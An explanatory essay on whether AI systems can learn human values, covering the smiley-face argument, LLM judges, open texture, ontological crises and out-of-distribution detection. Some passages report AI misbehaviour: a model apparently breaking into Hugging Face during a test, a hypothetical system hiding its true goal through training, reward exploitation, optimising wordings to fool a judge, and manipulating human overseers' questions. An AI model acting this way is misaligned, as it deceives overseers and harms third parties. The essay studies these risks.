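If the programmers added an instruction to adopt better values as soon as the machine understands them, they would have to write that instruction in code too, and any misunderstanding they wrote into it would remain. MIRI's technical agenda similarly noted that people do not give up contraception when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

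Bensinger's reply refutes Loosemore's argument in its general form, because a machine can know what someone meant and do something else without contradiction. But Bensinger's own argument assumes that the programmers fix the goal before the machine understands what they want. In a comment under *Magical Categories*, he suggested that the first AIs able to design better ones might be too dumb to understand human values. An AI that could work those values out reliably might already be too dangerous to ask.

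### The case that part of the problem is solved

Language models reversed that order. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could discuss ethical questions sensibly, and it was nowhere near able to take over the world. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His argument turns on a distinction between three achievements:

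- Understanding: the system knows what people value.
- Identification: developers have a function they can use to find out how good any outcome is.
- Caring: the system tries to bring about the outcomes people value.

A system might understand human values without giving developers a function that judges outcomes by those values, because it might lie or say nothing. Barnett claimed progress only on identification, which means obtaining such a function. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what people intended rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to show a successor to GPT-4 an outcome, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

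He also collected evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described how Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room after being told to fill a cauldron, and called the story a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early.

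Barnett thinks human-level judgement is a high enough standard. In Yudkowsky's story about a badly worded wish, someone asks for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, without saying that she should arrive unhurt. The person would readily have made the judgements that the wish left out, and Barnett argues that a language model can now supply them.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, went further and argued that making a system care about human values is also easier than Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky often compares training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who want ice cream. Pope replied that evolution could shape only people's learning process and innate rewards, and that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could make them want. Gradient descent,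 by contrast, adjusts the network itself, which will presumably have a concept of human values during training. He added that systems are easiest to train towards goals with many examples, and that human text is full of people acting on human values.

Pope argues that people like ice cream because eating it triggers an innate reward, and he concludes that developers should not reward bad actions. He admits that this is not easy, since many systems learn from reward models whose exact behaviour their developers do not know. His answer to Yudkowsky therefore depends on a recogniser that can identify even unfamiliar bad actions.

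*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written for the AI company Mechanize, responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book dismisses a model's friendly behaviour as weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained the model to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anybody. A coworker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

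The comparison is only partly fair, because people know a good deal about why colleagues share food, and nobody selected the colleague from thousands of candidates for seeming generous. But the complaint about predictions is reasonable. If friendly behaviour isn't evidence either way and bad behaviour confirms the theory, it is hard to see what today's systems could do that would count against it.

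### Why the critics were not persuaded

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He regards predicting approval as straightforward in theory and shaping preferences as hard. The complexity of human values matters because developers must get something complicated into the system's preferences, where small errors are dangerous. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the mechanism if such a machine were possible, but they do not bring it any closer.

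Bensinger expects a system's beliefs to be easier to get right than its preferences. A system with false beliefs about psychology or chemistry makes bad predictions, and reality "bites back", but a system with the wrong preferences can predict just as well as one with the right ones. A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers choose what to penalise in training, so if they penalise unkind behaviour as often as false statements, the system should learn kindness the same way it learns facts.

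Bensinger answered with the example of a system that developers want to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, but that acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds now will let it calculate more digits later, it makes diamonds throughout training. It earns the same reward as a system that wants diamonds, so developers cannot use the reward to tell them apart. The two rules for curvature and skin were indistinguishable in the same way on photographs of real faces. Bensinger's example shows that such a system is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one.

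Soares objected to Barnett's standard. He thinks the hard part is finding a concept that stays good when a superintelligence optimises for it, rather than knowing that one should call an ambulance for a woman in labour when the car has a flat tyre. He does not think ordinary people can find such a concept directly either. In his view, sensible answers to moral dilemmas contain too little of what people would use to choose a good future.

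He suspects that developers would do best to refer the system to what careful people would conclude after much thought, rather than try to describe the conclusion themselves. He warned that a language model imitating those people would not be an adequate substitute, because small flaws in how it imitates their thinking could lead to very different results.

When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said he did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before about 1990, to invent an indirect scheme of this kind when asked what superintelligent machines should do. The cut-off date matters because later text contains such schemes. It also contains the argument about smiley faces, so a current model's good answer on that subject is weak evidence of how it would judge an object nobody has discussed.

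### What the texts of 2006 and 2008 claim

The older texts support part of each side's account. In a message of 6 June 2006 that Hibbard kept on his website, Yudkowsky called the difficulty a general problem with supervised learning and said Hibbard had not shown any algorithm that avoided it. This claim concerns which cases a trained program will accept. But in the same message he also warned against calling such a machine stupid, which makes sense only if the machine may be highly intelligent.

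*Magical Categories* is more explicit about classification. In it, Yudkowsky says novices believe the task is to coerce an AI into doing what people want, but "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". The AI has to be taught the boundaries of categories like "good", which no training data can fully delineate. He adds that people underestimate how hard it is to learn such a concept from examples. This does not fit easily with his later statement that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences rather than predictions.

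Classification and motivation are hard to separate in Hibbard's 2001 design, because the recogniser's output is the reward. If the recogniser learns the wrong concept, the machine gets the wrong goal, whatever else it knows about happiness. Yudkowsky claimed that people would have great trouble conveying the right concept by labelling examples, and language models are evidence against the more pessimistic versions of that claim. He never claimed that a superintelligence would be unable to form the concept somewhere in its mind, and in June 2006 he agreed that it could tell smiley faces from smiles.

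Other writings from MIRI are similarly mixed. Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* called software that does what its user means a "major, nontrivial technical challenge". An early version of Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* warned that a formal specification could fit human intentions poorly, and raised open problems in learning values from labelled data. During the exchange with Barnett, Soares pointed to a different sentence in the paper's abstract, which warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions might still not act on them. MIRI had therefore identified both the difficulty of specifying what people intend and the difficulty of getting a machine to act on it before language models became capable.

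### Knowing, saying and rewarding

A system's network may represent a concept of happiness internally, the system may be able to state the concept when asked, or the concept may determine the score used in training. Even if a system represents the concept and can state it, its training score may be based on something else.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a network already contains two features, a perfect one for "happy person", *h*, and one for "smile shape", *s*. In every training picture the two agree, so happy people have *h* = *s* = 1 and everything else has *h* = *s* = 0. Positive examples should score 2 and negative ones −2. Any score of the form

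*ah* + *bs* − 2, with *a* + *b* = 4

fits perfectly. The fit with the smallest weights is *a* = *b* = 2, which relies equally on both features. An exaggerated smiley face, with *h* = 0 and *s* = 3, then scores 4, a probability of 98 per cent. The network has a perfect concept of a happy person and still accepts the smiley face, because the training examples gave it no reason to prefer that concept to the shape.

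Something similar can happen when developers train a language model on a score from another source. The model may explain very well what its users want, while training rewards it for whatever the score measures. The two can differ greatly. In 2026, for example, one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for help with a task from a test called ExploitGym.

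If asked, the model could presumably have explained that nobody wanted it to attack another company. The incident makes everyday experience with AI systems less reassuring than Barnett and colleagues took it to be. But it does not show that the model had alien goals of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and the 2025 essay accepts exploiting a scoring system as a plausible risk.

### Asking a language model for the score

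Developers can bring the three closer together by letting a language model act as the judge:

1. The developer writes a question, such as "Would the people affected by this be happy, in the sense they care about?"
2. The judge receives the question with a description or picture of an outcome.
3. The developer reads off the probabilities that the judge gives to "yes" and "no".
4. The logarithm of P(yes)/P(no) becomes the score, which can rank plans or train another system.

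If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 98 per cent, the score is about 3.9. A smile classifier computes the same kind of score, but the judge produces it by answering a question about happiness, so the concept of happiness that it can state now helps determine the reward. Companies already use versions of this method. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Pope considered arguably the best alignment technique for language models in 2023, a model judges responses according to written principles.

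A language model used as a judge improves on the recogniser of 2001. It has learned from text about statues, dolls, forced smiles and drug-induced bliss, so nobody needs to label each of these as a negative example. It should also reject a molecular smiley face if it receives an accurate description of one, which greatly weakens the example that made the objection famous.

One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post was unimpressed, because a program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve the alignment problem. Others replied that a stranger lacks the context and is too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model can read the whole plan and answer at once. These advantages make the model a more useful judge, but its answers can still be wrong.

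Tests of learned judges give reason for caution. Changes in wording substantially affected the accuracy of the reward models in reWordBench and the vision-language model PaliGemma, even on ordinary text and ordinary faces. Wording probably matters even more in strange cases. A cheerful phrase could lead Delphi to accept an atrocity. Current models contain far more knowledge than Delphi, but their judgments also depend on wording.

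*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* compares AIs with strange motivations to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make and can still be reliable enough for real use, even outside their training data. But the essay says that if such AIs are smarter than people, relying on them to turn down chances to gain power is extremely dangerous.

How reliable a model needs to be depends on who or what chooses its inputs. When a model judges another system that is optimising for a high score, that system will favour whatever the judge overrates. Barnett and colleagues play down models' odd behaviour on specially constructed inputs because they see no reason to think a superintelligence would operate among inputs selected to mislead it. Their reasoning may hold for a system answering customers' questions, but it does not hold for a judge whose score is being optimised.

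### The small, pale, stupid fellow

Stuart Armstrong, who studies how AI systems extend human concepts to new situations, tried a more unusual case in 2026. He based it on an old story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken, showing everyone that the definition has failed.

Armstrong gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of the story, in which a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener, A, grabs "one of his fellows", B, by the neck and argues that B is not a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener, C, replies that B fits the definition and that it would be wrong to exclude him. Armstrong asked the model who was right.

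Claude sided with C, arguing that being small, pale or slow does not make anyone less human. It recognised the resemblance to the Diogenes story and suggested that A should have looked for a plucked bird instead of grabbing his neighbour, but it did not consider that B might be the bird.

This was a single informal trial, and Armstrong admits that the prompt was misleading. "Fellow" usually means a person, and the description never mentions a beak or wings. Many human readers would have given the same answer, which was sensible given only those words. A reader of his post pointed out that Diogenes's audience saw the chicken, whereas the model had only a few words.

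Still, the trial shows that a judge needs both a good concept and a description that includes the relevant features. Claude reasoned well about the concept of a human being but got the case wrong because the description left those features out. Armstrong notes that people can describe a loving relationship so that it sounds like slavery, or slavery so that it sounds ideal. Similarly, a judge with an excellent concept of happiness could approve a galaxy of smiley faces if the description mentioned only "trillions of permanently smiling residents".

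One remedy is to give the judge pictures or sensor readings, or to have another program describe the scene accurately. Armstrong agreed that a good scene describer would solve the chicken case, but he expected any such program to fail on some other unfamiliar scene. The describer is also a learned recogniser, so it can be wrong about unfamiliar inputs.

Who writes the description also matters. Suppose a judge rejects a bad plan under 99 per cent of possible wordings, and its errors on different wordings are independent. If the system proposing the plan can try 300 wordings and submit the one that scores best, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If the developers instead obtain five descriptions from sources the system cannot influence and follow the majority verdict, the chance of approval falls to about one in 100,000.

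Real errors are not independent, so both figures are idealised. A judge with a good understanding of the case might reject all 300 wordings, and five honest describers might all miss the same detail. Describers are most likely to miss the same detail when the object is so new that nobody yet knows which details matter.

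## Novel cases that the labels never decided

Some objects are so new that people would disagree about how to classify them even with a complete description, which leaves no agreed answer to test a classifier against. Yudkowsky expected new technology to keep producing such cases, and he used the example of a hospital patient.

### Life support and ancient Greece

Terri Schiavo spent 15 years with severe brain damage, fed through a tube. Her husband wanted to stop the feeding, and her parents fought him in the courts until she died in 2005. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that has learned to tell living people from dead ones by studying pictures from ancient Greece. Could it work out whether ending Schiavo's life support would be murder? He thinks not, for these reasons:

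1. People label a case by weighing whatever seems relevant to it.
2. Nobody in ancient Greece went on breathing for years with half their brain gone, so people labelling those pictures never had to ask whether breathing or thinking mattered more.
3. As with the photographs of smiles, no learner can recover a consideration that made no difference to any label.
4. The labels therefore hold no information about Schiavo, and a more intelligent learner would find none either.

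A set of labels fits many concepts, and some novel cases add a further problem because the labelers themselves have no opinion about them yet. People who label photographs of smiles already have an opinion about carved masks, so a trainer can show them a mask and record the answer. A Greek physician who met Schiavo would have had no opinion ready, and asking for one might only have started an argument.

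The argument is strongest for labelled pictures. It is weaker for language models, which also learn from writings that bear on Schiavo's case, such as Greek works on duties to the sick or on what makes a life worth living. But Americans in 2005 had all those ideas available, drew on ideas at least as old, and still reached opposite conclusions, so a machine that learned them would have the relevant considerations but not a verdict.

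Yudkowsky uses both the Schiavo case and the molecular smiley face to argue that a category's boundary depends on people's values. Almost everyone rejects the smiley face at once, so a recogniser that accepts it is wrong. People disagree about Schiavo, however, so any verdict a recogniser gives on her case will match some people's values and conflict with others'.

People can also disagree because their purposes differ. Someone sorting artworks can rightly count the Mona Lisa as smiling, while someone who wants a machine to make people happy can rightly not count her, and would be alarmed if the machine started painting copies. Designers can deal with such disagreements by saying what the classification is for. That would not have helped in the Schiavo case, since both sides knew they were deciding whether to let her die.

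### Words that leave cases open

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a similar difficulty in 1945 and called it open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says that a word has open texture if there could be an object that neither the word's established use nor any other fact places inside or outside its meaning. Waismann imagined finding a cat in the next room and then watching it grow to a gigantic size, or come back to life after dying. Nothing people have said about cats so far settles whether this animal is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

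Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness, which people can reduce by drawing a line. If "tall man" is too vague, they can agree that it means a man of at least 1.835 metres. They cannot close the gaps in "cat" this way, because nobody knows in advance where the gaps are. In another example, which Shapiro and Roberts quote from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, "mother" was not vague while the same woman produced the egg, carried the child and, usually, brought it up. Once medicine allowed different women to do these things, it became pointless to ask which was the real mother.

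Many philosophers make an exception for words such as "gold" that name natural kinds. They think "gold" refers to whatever underlying nature gold samples share, and that scientists will eventually settle the strange cases. If happiness were a natural kind, neuroscientists might settle its strange cases too. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on whether natural kinds exist, but they point out that people also classify things for purposes unrelated to science. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. Even if researchers found a single brain state behind all ordinary happiness, people could still ask whether that state was what they wanted a machine to produce.

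### How the parts of happiness separate

Happiness means several things that usually go together, so everybody agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018) describes surveys in which which region is happiest depends on the question. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when they rate how meaningful their lives are.

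Alexander imagines a child who learns the word "happiness" from examples like the millionaire and the prisoner. She can't learn from them whether happiness consists of a good opinion of one's life or of pleasant emotions. If she later hears about a Finn who has a better opinion of his life and a Costa Rican who has more pleasant emotions, she will have a view about which is happier, perhaps because of some accident in how she learned the word. Another child may have the opposite view. The two could agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness and never discover that they mean different things by it.

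Two strongly correlated measures can still disagree at the extremes. Suppose two measures of happiness follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. Among a million people, the top scorer on the first measure is about 4.9 standard deviations above average. On the second measure, that person is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above average, and about six people score higher.

Someone who ranks sixth or seventh in happiness out of a million is still very happy, so the statistics alone give little cause for alarm. Alexander noticed this and doubted that his metaphor was strong enough for morality. He compared moral theories to train lines around San Francisco that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then split towards Richmond and Warm Springs. In ordinary life, religious believers and utilitarians (who want to maximise total well-being) agree that people should give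 to charity and not steal from the poor. But a utilitarian with unlimited power might fill the universe with rats on heroin, which a believer would consider an abomination rather than a good second choice.

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that positive emotion and meaning conflict everywhere, not only at the extremes. It argues that the most meaningful lives are constant struggles for an important goal, so people give up positive emotion for meaning. This cannot be a universal rule, because Alexander's prisoner may have neither. Labels contain the least information about features that have never conflicted. Where positive emotion and meaning do conflict in everyday life, people's ordinary choices help a learner by showing how much of one they would give up for the other.

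Future technology could separate such features in several ways:

| Case | What remains | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| A person on a permanent drip of a euphoric drug | Pleasant feelings, smiles, probably a high rating of their own life | The friends, work and successes that people are usually happy about |
| A tiny program with its happiness counter set to a googolplex | A number that is supposed to measure happiness | Feelings, a body, a life, and perhaps anyone to be happy |
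| An uploaded mind, a simulation of one person's brain that talks and plans as they did | Memories, friendships, projects, reports of happiness | A living body, brain chemistry, and the certainty that there is only one of them |

The easiest case is the program from Yudkowsky's essay. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, more zeros than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet a program can store it as the short expression 10^(10^100). Few people would accept that this creates more happiness than all of human history, but a recogniser that had learned to infer happiness from reported numbers might classify it that way.

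People disagree more about the drugged patient. Someone who thinks happiness is a feeling has no reason to deny that the patient is happy, but someone who uses the word to mean a good life will deny it. Hibbard belongs to the second group because he appeals to long-term life satisfaction, but a patient on the drip might sincerely report being satisfied for decades.

The uploaded mind keeps nearly everything that Hibbard listed, including love, meaningful work and curious conversation, but it lacks features that no labeller had reason to mention. *Reward splintering for AI design* points out that people take for granted that a happy being is biological and has a continuous experience and identity. Copying an upload could break the last of these assumptions. If a thousand identical copies enjoy the same afternoon, people will have to decide whether that is a thousand times as much happiness,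 and photographs of smiling faces won't help them decide.

### When the goal refers to something the new model lacks

Features can also separate because a machine learns more about the world. Armstrong calls it model splintering when the concepts that define a goal break down as the world, or the machine's model of it, changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, describes a hypothetical police machine that learned an old definition of death, under which a person dies when their heart stops. It would arrest heart transplant surgeons for multiple killings. The definition used to work because a stopped heart, permanent unconsciousness and a decaying brain always went together. Once surgeons could stop a heart and have the patient walking the next day, people had to choose which of these features mattered. They generally settled on the brain,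 but will have to choose again if doctors learn to rebuild brains.

Sometimes an old concept can plausibly be extended in only one way. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong told Filan that physicists had little choice about how to extend the idea of energy when relativity replaced Newton's mechanics. But temperature can be extended in at least two ways, as the physicist's quantity that relates energy to entropy or as the sensation of feeling hot or cold.

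The most extreme form is what de Blanc (2011) called an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. If the agent's goal refers to those things and a better ontology replaces them, the agent may no longer be able to tell which outcomes are good. De Blanc's example is a machine that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. After the machine adopts quantum theory, its most basic description of the world may not include atoms.

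De Blanc worked through a much simpler case. A machine believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. To translate the goal, de Blanc's program did the following:

1. It looked for a way to translate each place in the new corridor into places in the old one, and a second translation back again.
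2. It scored each pair of translations by how well either model could predict the other's movements and sensor readings, using KL divergence to measure the errors.
3. It improved the translations step by step from random starting points, and de Blanc kept the best result of ten runs.
4. It gave each new place the value of the old place it corresponded to, or an average where it corresponded to more than one.

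The first three columns below show his result. The last column applies his translation to a different goal, in the third of the original four places.

| New place | Matching old place | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

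For the original goal, the method gives the answer most people would expect. The other goal is ambiguous, because the third place in the old corridor was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the new corridor these are different places, and the method favors the one next to the right end. If the programmer had chosen the third place because an electrical socket was two steps from the left end, the machine would go to the wrong place, because the translation depends only on how the two models are built and neither model includes the programmer's reason.

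De Blanc mentions that defining the goal entirely by the machine's own inputs, such as camera images or a reward signal, would avoid such crises, because those inputs stay the same when the machine changes its theory of the world. He rejects this approach because people care about the world outside the machine, and the machine may learn to manipulate the signal. A machine that valued images of smiling faces would keep the same goal whatever its theory of the world, but images alone would satisfy that goal, even if nobody was smiling.

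Machines would probably lose a concept completely less often than the quantum example suggests. Physicists still use the concept of a table, even though the basic equations of physics have no term for tables. A capable machine would presumably also describe the world at several levels and keep people, faces and feelings at one of them. It is more likely to face cases like the longer corridor, where the old concept remains but fits the new situation in more than one way.

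### Why nobody can just drop "suffering"

In 2026 Armstrong argued that extending values is harder than extending empirical concepts, which people use to describe and predict the world. Scientists can discard an empirical concept that fails. They refined the concept of heat but dropped vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force, and lost nothing useful. A machine with the goal of preventing human suffering cannot discard the concept of suffering without discarding its goal. It has to find a new definition that keeps what people cared about.

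He also argued that more observation would eventually settle how to extend an empirical concept to new cases, but not how to extend a value. A better theory of heat makes better predictions, whereas two definitions of suffering that disagree about uploaded minds may predict every observation equally well. In one of his examples, a program playing a boat-racing game explores until it finds that circling endlessly earns the most points. Exploration can teach the program that fact, but the program also has to understand that nobody wanted the boat to circle.

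People do abandon value concepts, so the contrast is not absolute. Many societies once expected men to fight duels over their honour, and most people now regard this as a waste of life. But those who gave up duelling judged that honour was not worth dying for. A machine that loses a concept while updating its model of physics has made no such judgement, and its designers would have good reason to object.

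### What would make an extension correct

If the labels don't decide a case, something else has to determine whether a recogniser gets it right. One candidate is what the labellers would say now if someone showed them the case. Developers can measure this, but it makes moral progress look like error. Armstrong gave Filan the example of the American Declaration of Independence, which states that all men are created equal. Its signers did not intend to give women the vote, but a fairly direct argument leads from their words to the suffragettes' position. A recogniser of equality that matched the signers' verdicts in 1776 would have rejected votes for women, which most people now accept.

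Using what the labellers would say after reflection avoids this problem. Yudkowsky allows for either standard, since he calls the correct classification a property of the user's preferences or, for those who prefer it, of an "idealized abstract dynamic" that they call right. But reflection may not lead everyone to the same answer. Alexander doubts that it would lead even him to a single one. He feels morally drawn to follow all the train lines at once, so after they diverge, every destination seems repugnant by the standard of another line. The answer may also depend on how people reflect. Someone could start from particular judgements and look for principles that fit them, or start from principles such as consistency and revise the judgements. Armstrong told Filan that he did not know which approach would work better.

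The remaining possibility is that no answer is correct until somebody decides. This fits open texture best. Shapiro and Roberts say that communities may include or exclude the new object, let the word take on two meanings, or invent new terms such as "gestational mother". Dictionary editors and parliaments regularly make such decisions, and nobody needs to suppose that a correct answer already existed.

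Inventing a new term is riskier when the old term defines a machine's goal. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives the example of people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. A psychologist might find it useful to give these people's happiness a separate name. But a machine whose goal is to increase happiness in the original sense may then freely sacrifice theirs to other ends, since it no longer counts toward the goal.

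Some undecided cases may also have an answer that nobody knows yet. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge, a distinction that matters for uploaded minds. There may be an undiscovered fact about whether an upload feels anything, but whether its feelings should count as the kind of happiness a machine ought to produce may depend on a decision. A parliament can make that decision by voting, but it cannot settle by vote whether uploads feel anything. If it voted that they feel nothing, it might be ignoring real pain.

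Alexander says the conflict between moral intuitions troubles only people who, like him, think morality depends on human conceptions of it. He says those who believe in moral facts should simply do what is right. But as Armstrong points out, neither side has a finished moral system to put into a machine, so designers face much the same practical problem whichever side is correct.

The meaning of a recogniser's score depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose a recogniser gives an uploaded mind a 50 per cent probability of being happy. If the standard is what people think now, the score may be exactly right, because half of all people might say the mind is happy. If the standard is what people would conclude after reflection, the score is a guess about the result of a discussion that nobody has held. If there is no fact until someone decides, the score cannot be right or wrong, and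 a machine that acts on it makes the decision itself.

### Leading people to an answer

People are not reliable at extending their own values to new cases either. Armstrong remarked to Filan that human feelings about equality can support many different conclusions, and that a suitable story can make almost any behaviour seem fair or unfair. The way a case is described probably affects judgments about uploads too. People might answer differently if asked whether a grandmother whose brain has been scanned should go on enjoying her garden than if asked whether to spend electricity on a program that imitates a dead woman.

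A capable machine could exploit this. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers a machine that can choose between two questions and predict the answer to each. If the answers imply different goals, the machine effectively picks its own goal by picking the question, and people merely approve it. Designers could train it to avoid questions that people call manipulative. But once the machine is capable enough, it can also predict and influence which questions people will call manipulative. People's answers then give it no independent information, because it could have arranged for different ones.

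Armstrong told Filan that the number of possible extensions is huge and always growing, but that few of them are acceptable, and he wants only to find one of those. Nobody knows the ideal balance between liberty and freedom from pain, yet many different balances would produce very good worlds. The police machine that arrests heart surgeons is wrong under every serious definition of death. Filan offered an even stranger extension, in which someone who wants a high bank balance starts wanting a low one when the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a particular length. Armstrong would ignore that possibility unless something in the person's behaviour suggested it.

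This reply covers molecular smiley faces and the googolplex counter. It helps less when every serious answer seems terrible to somebody, as with a universe full of euphoric rats. A reader of Alexander's essay suggested staying close to things that several moral systems agree are good. Another reader answered that this is excellent advice for anyone who can't remake the world, which is currently everyone, but that it runs into trouble when people imagine a being that can.

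People can sometimes avoid having to decide a hard case by not creating it. Human rights are fairly easy to apply because a clear gap separates humans from other animals, and Armstrong observed that they would be much more complicated if Neanderthals had survived. He suggested that people might either draw the boundary generously or not create beings near it. They could choose not to create uploaded minds, which nobody has made yet. They could not have avoided the Schiavo case this way, because the doctors who kept her alive were using ordinary medicine and had not set out to create a new kind of case.

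## Detecting unfamiliar cases and asking people about them

If a recogniser could detect that a molecular smiley face is unlike anything in its training data, it could withhold its score and leave the decision to people. The least demanding method needs only the trained network. Others also need several recognisers, unlabelled examples of the new cases, or people with time to answer questions.

### Scoring how familiar an input is

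An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a familiarity score and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. Many detectors work on a finished classifier without retraining it. They commonly use one of these scores:

- Maximum probability is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any category.
- The energy score is log(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …), where s₁, s₂ and so on are the classifier's scores for its categories.
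- Distance in feature space compares an input's features with the average features of each category in the training data, and uses the distance to the nearest average. The usual version, Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to a difference in a feature that varied little during training.

The choice matters for the recogniser that measures only mouth curvature *c* and skin *s*. Under the smallest-weights rule, a real smile scores 2 and an exaggerated smiley face without skin scores 11, so the smiley face also has the higher maximum probability. If the category "no smile" always scores 0, their energy scores are 2.1 and 11.0. Both methods rate the smiley face as more familiar than the real smile because they are calculated from the recogniser's incorrect scores.

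Distance works much better here. Suppose that curvature in smiling portraits averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that resemblance to skin also averages 1 but with a standard deviation of only 0.05. If the two vary independently, the squared distance from an average smile is

((*c* − 1)/0.2)² + ((*s* − 1)/0.05)²

If the features follow bell curves, about 95 per cent of smiling portraits have a distance score below 6. The smiley face, with *c* = 3 and *s* = 0, scores 500. Because skin hardly varied in the portraits, the recogniser learned to ignore it, while the distance score is very sensitive to it.

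This only works if the network has a feature that responds to skin. Training a network to separate smiles from frowns is unlikely to produce one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is general, because a classifier can be uncertain about an ordinary input and an input from a new source can have ordinary features. They found that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch.

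### Results on near and far cases

Researchers divide unfamiliar cases into near and far. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used set of tests, near cases show new kinds of object in a familiar style, while far cases also differ obviously in style. For a classifier of handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing in a similar style are near cases and colour photographs are far ones.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tried 21 detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers. They set each threshold to accept 95 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, then counted how many unfamiliar images got through. With their most accurate classifier and the best detector for each collection, the results were:

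| Unfamiliar images | Share wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, photographs checked to exclude ImageNet categories | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k, objects that ImageNet had mislabelled | 65.0% |

Some figures for older collections are too high because those collections include a few objects that belong to ImageNet categories. All the figures make detection look better than it would be in practice, because a developer would not know in advance which of the 21 detectors would do best.

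The last collection is unusually hard because each picture in it had already misled somebody. It consists of 655 ImageNet pictures that show something outside the dataset's 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb, a small fish labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray.

Vision-language models detect unfamiliar objects much better when given their names. Such a model can compare a picture with the names of the familiar categories and with a second list of other things. When a language model wrote the second list, eight vision-language models accepted an average of 58.6 per cent of the mislabelled objects as familiar. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the objects' real names, the average fell to 13.8 per cent. The models could distinguish most of these objects, but the language model's list did not include the right names. A developer who adds "smiley face" to the list will probably catch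 smiley faces, but objects nobody has listed may still be missed.

A molecular smiley face is hard to class as near or far. Its style is nothing like a portrait's, so it should count as far, but it keeps the feature that matters most to a smile recogniser. Even a single detector can perform very differently on near and far cases. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes one that treated the photographs of CIFAR-100 as familiar. It also accepted as familiar 0.01 per cent of handwritten digits, but 60 per cent of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a closely related collection.

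Larger general-purpose networks may improve detection. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this improvement on images and text. But *ICONIC-444* (2026) found that detectors built on CLIP, a vision-language model, did poorly on specialised industrial photographs, a kind of image that CLIP's training had barely covered.

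### Training a detector on known outliers

Developers could also collect dolls, masks and cartoons and train the detector to reject them. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested what a detector learns from such examples. It measured the detector's success by AUROC, which *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) explains as the probability of correctly separating a familiar input from an unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 50 per cent.

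The usual test trains the detector on half of an unfamiliar collection and tests it on the other half. Lee and Kang also ran a stricter test, in which the detector trained on several unfamiliar collections and then faced a different one. These are the results for a simple detector that could use all of the network's features, next to a distance-based score with no training on outliers:

| Familiar images | Trained, usual test | Trained, new collection | No outlier training |
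|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

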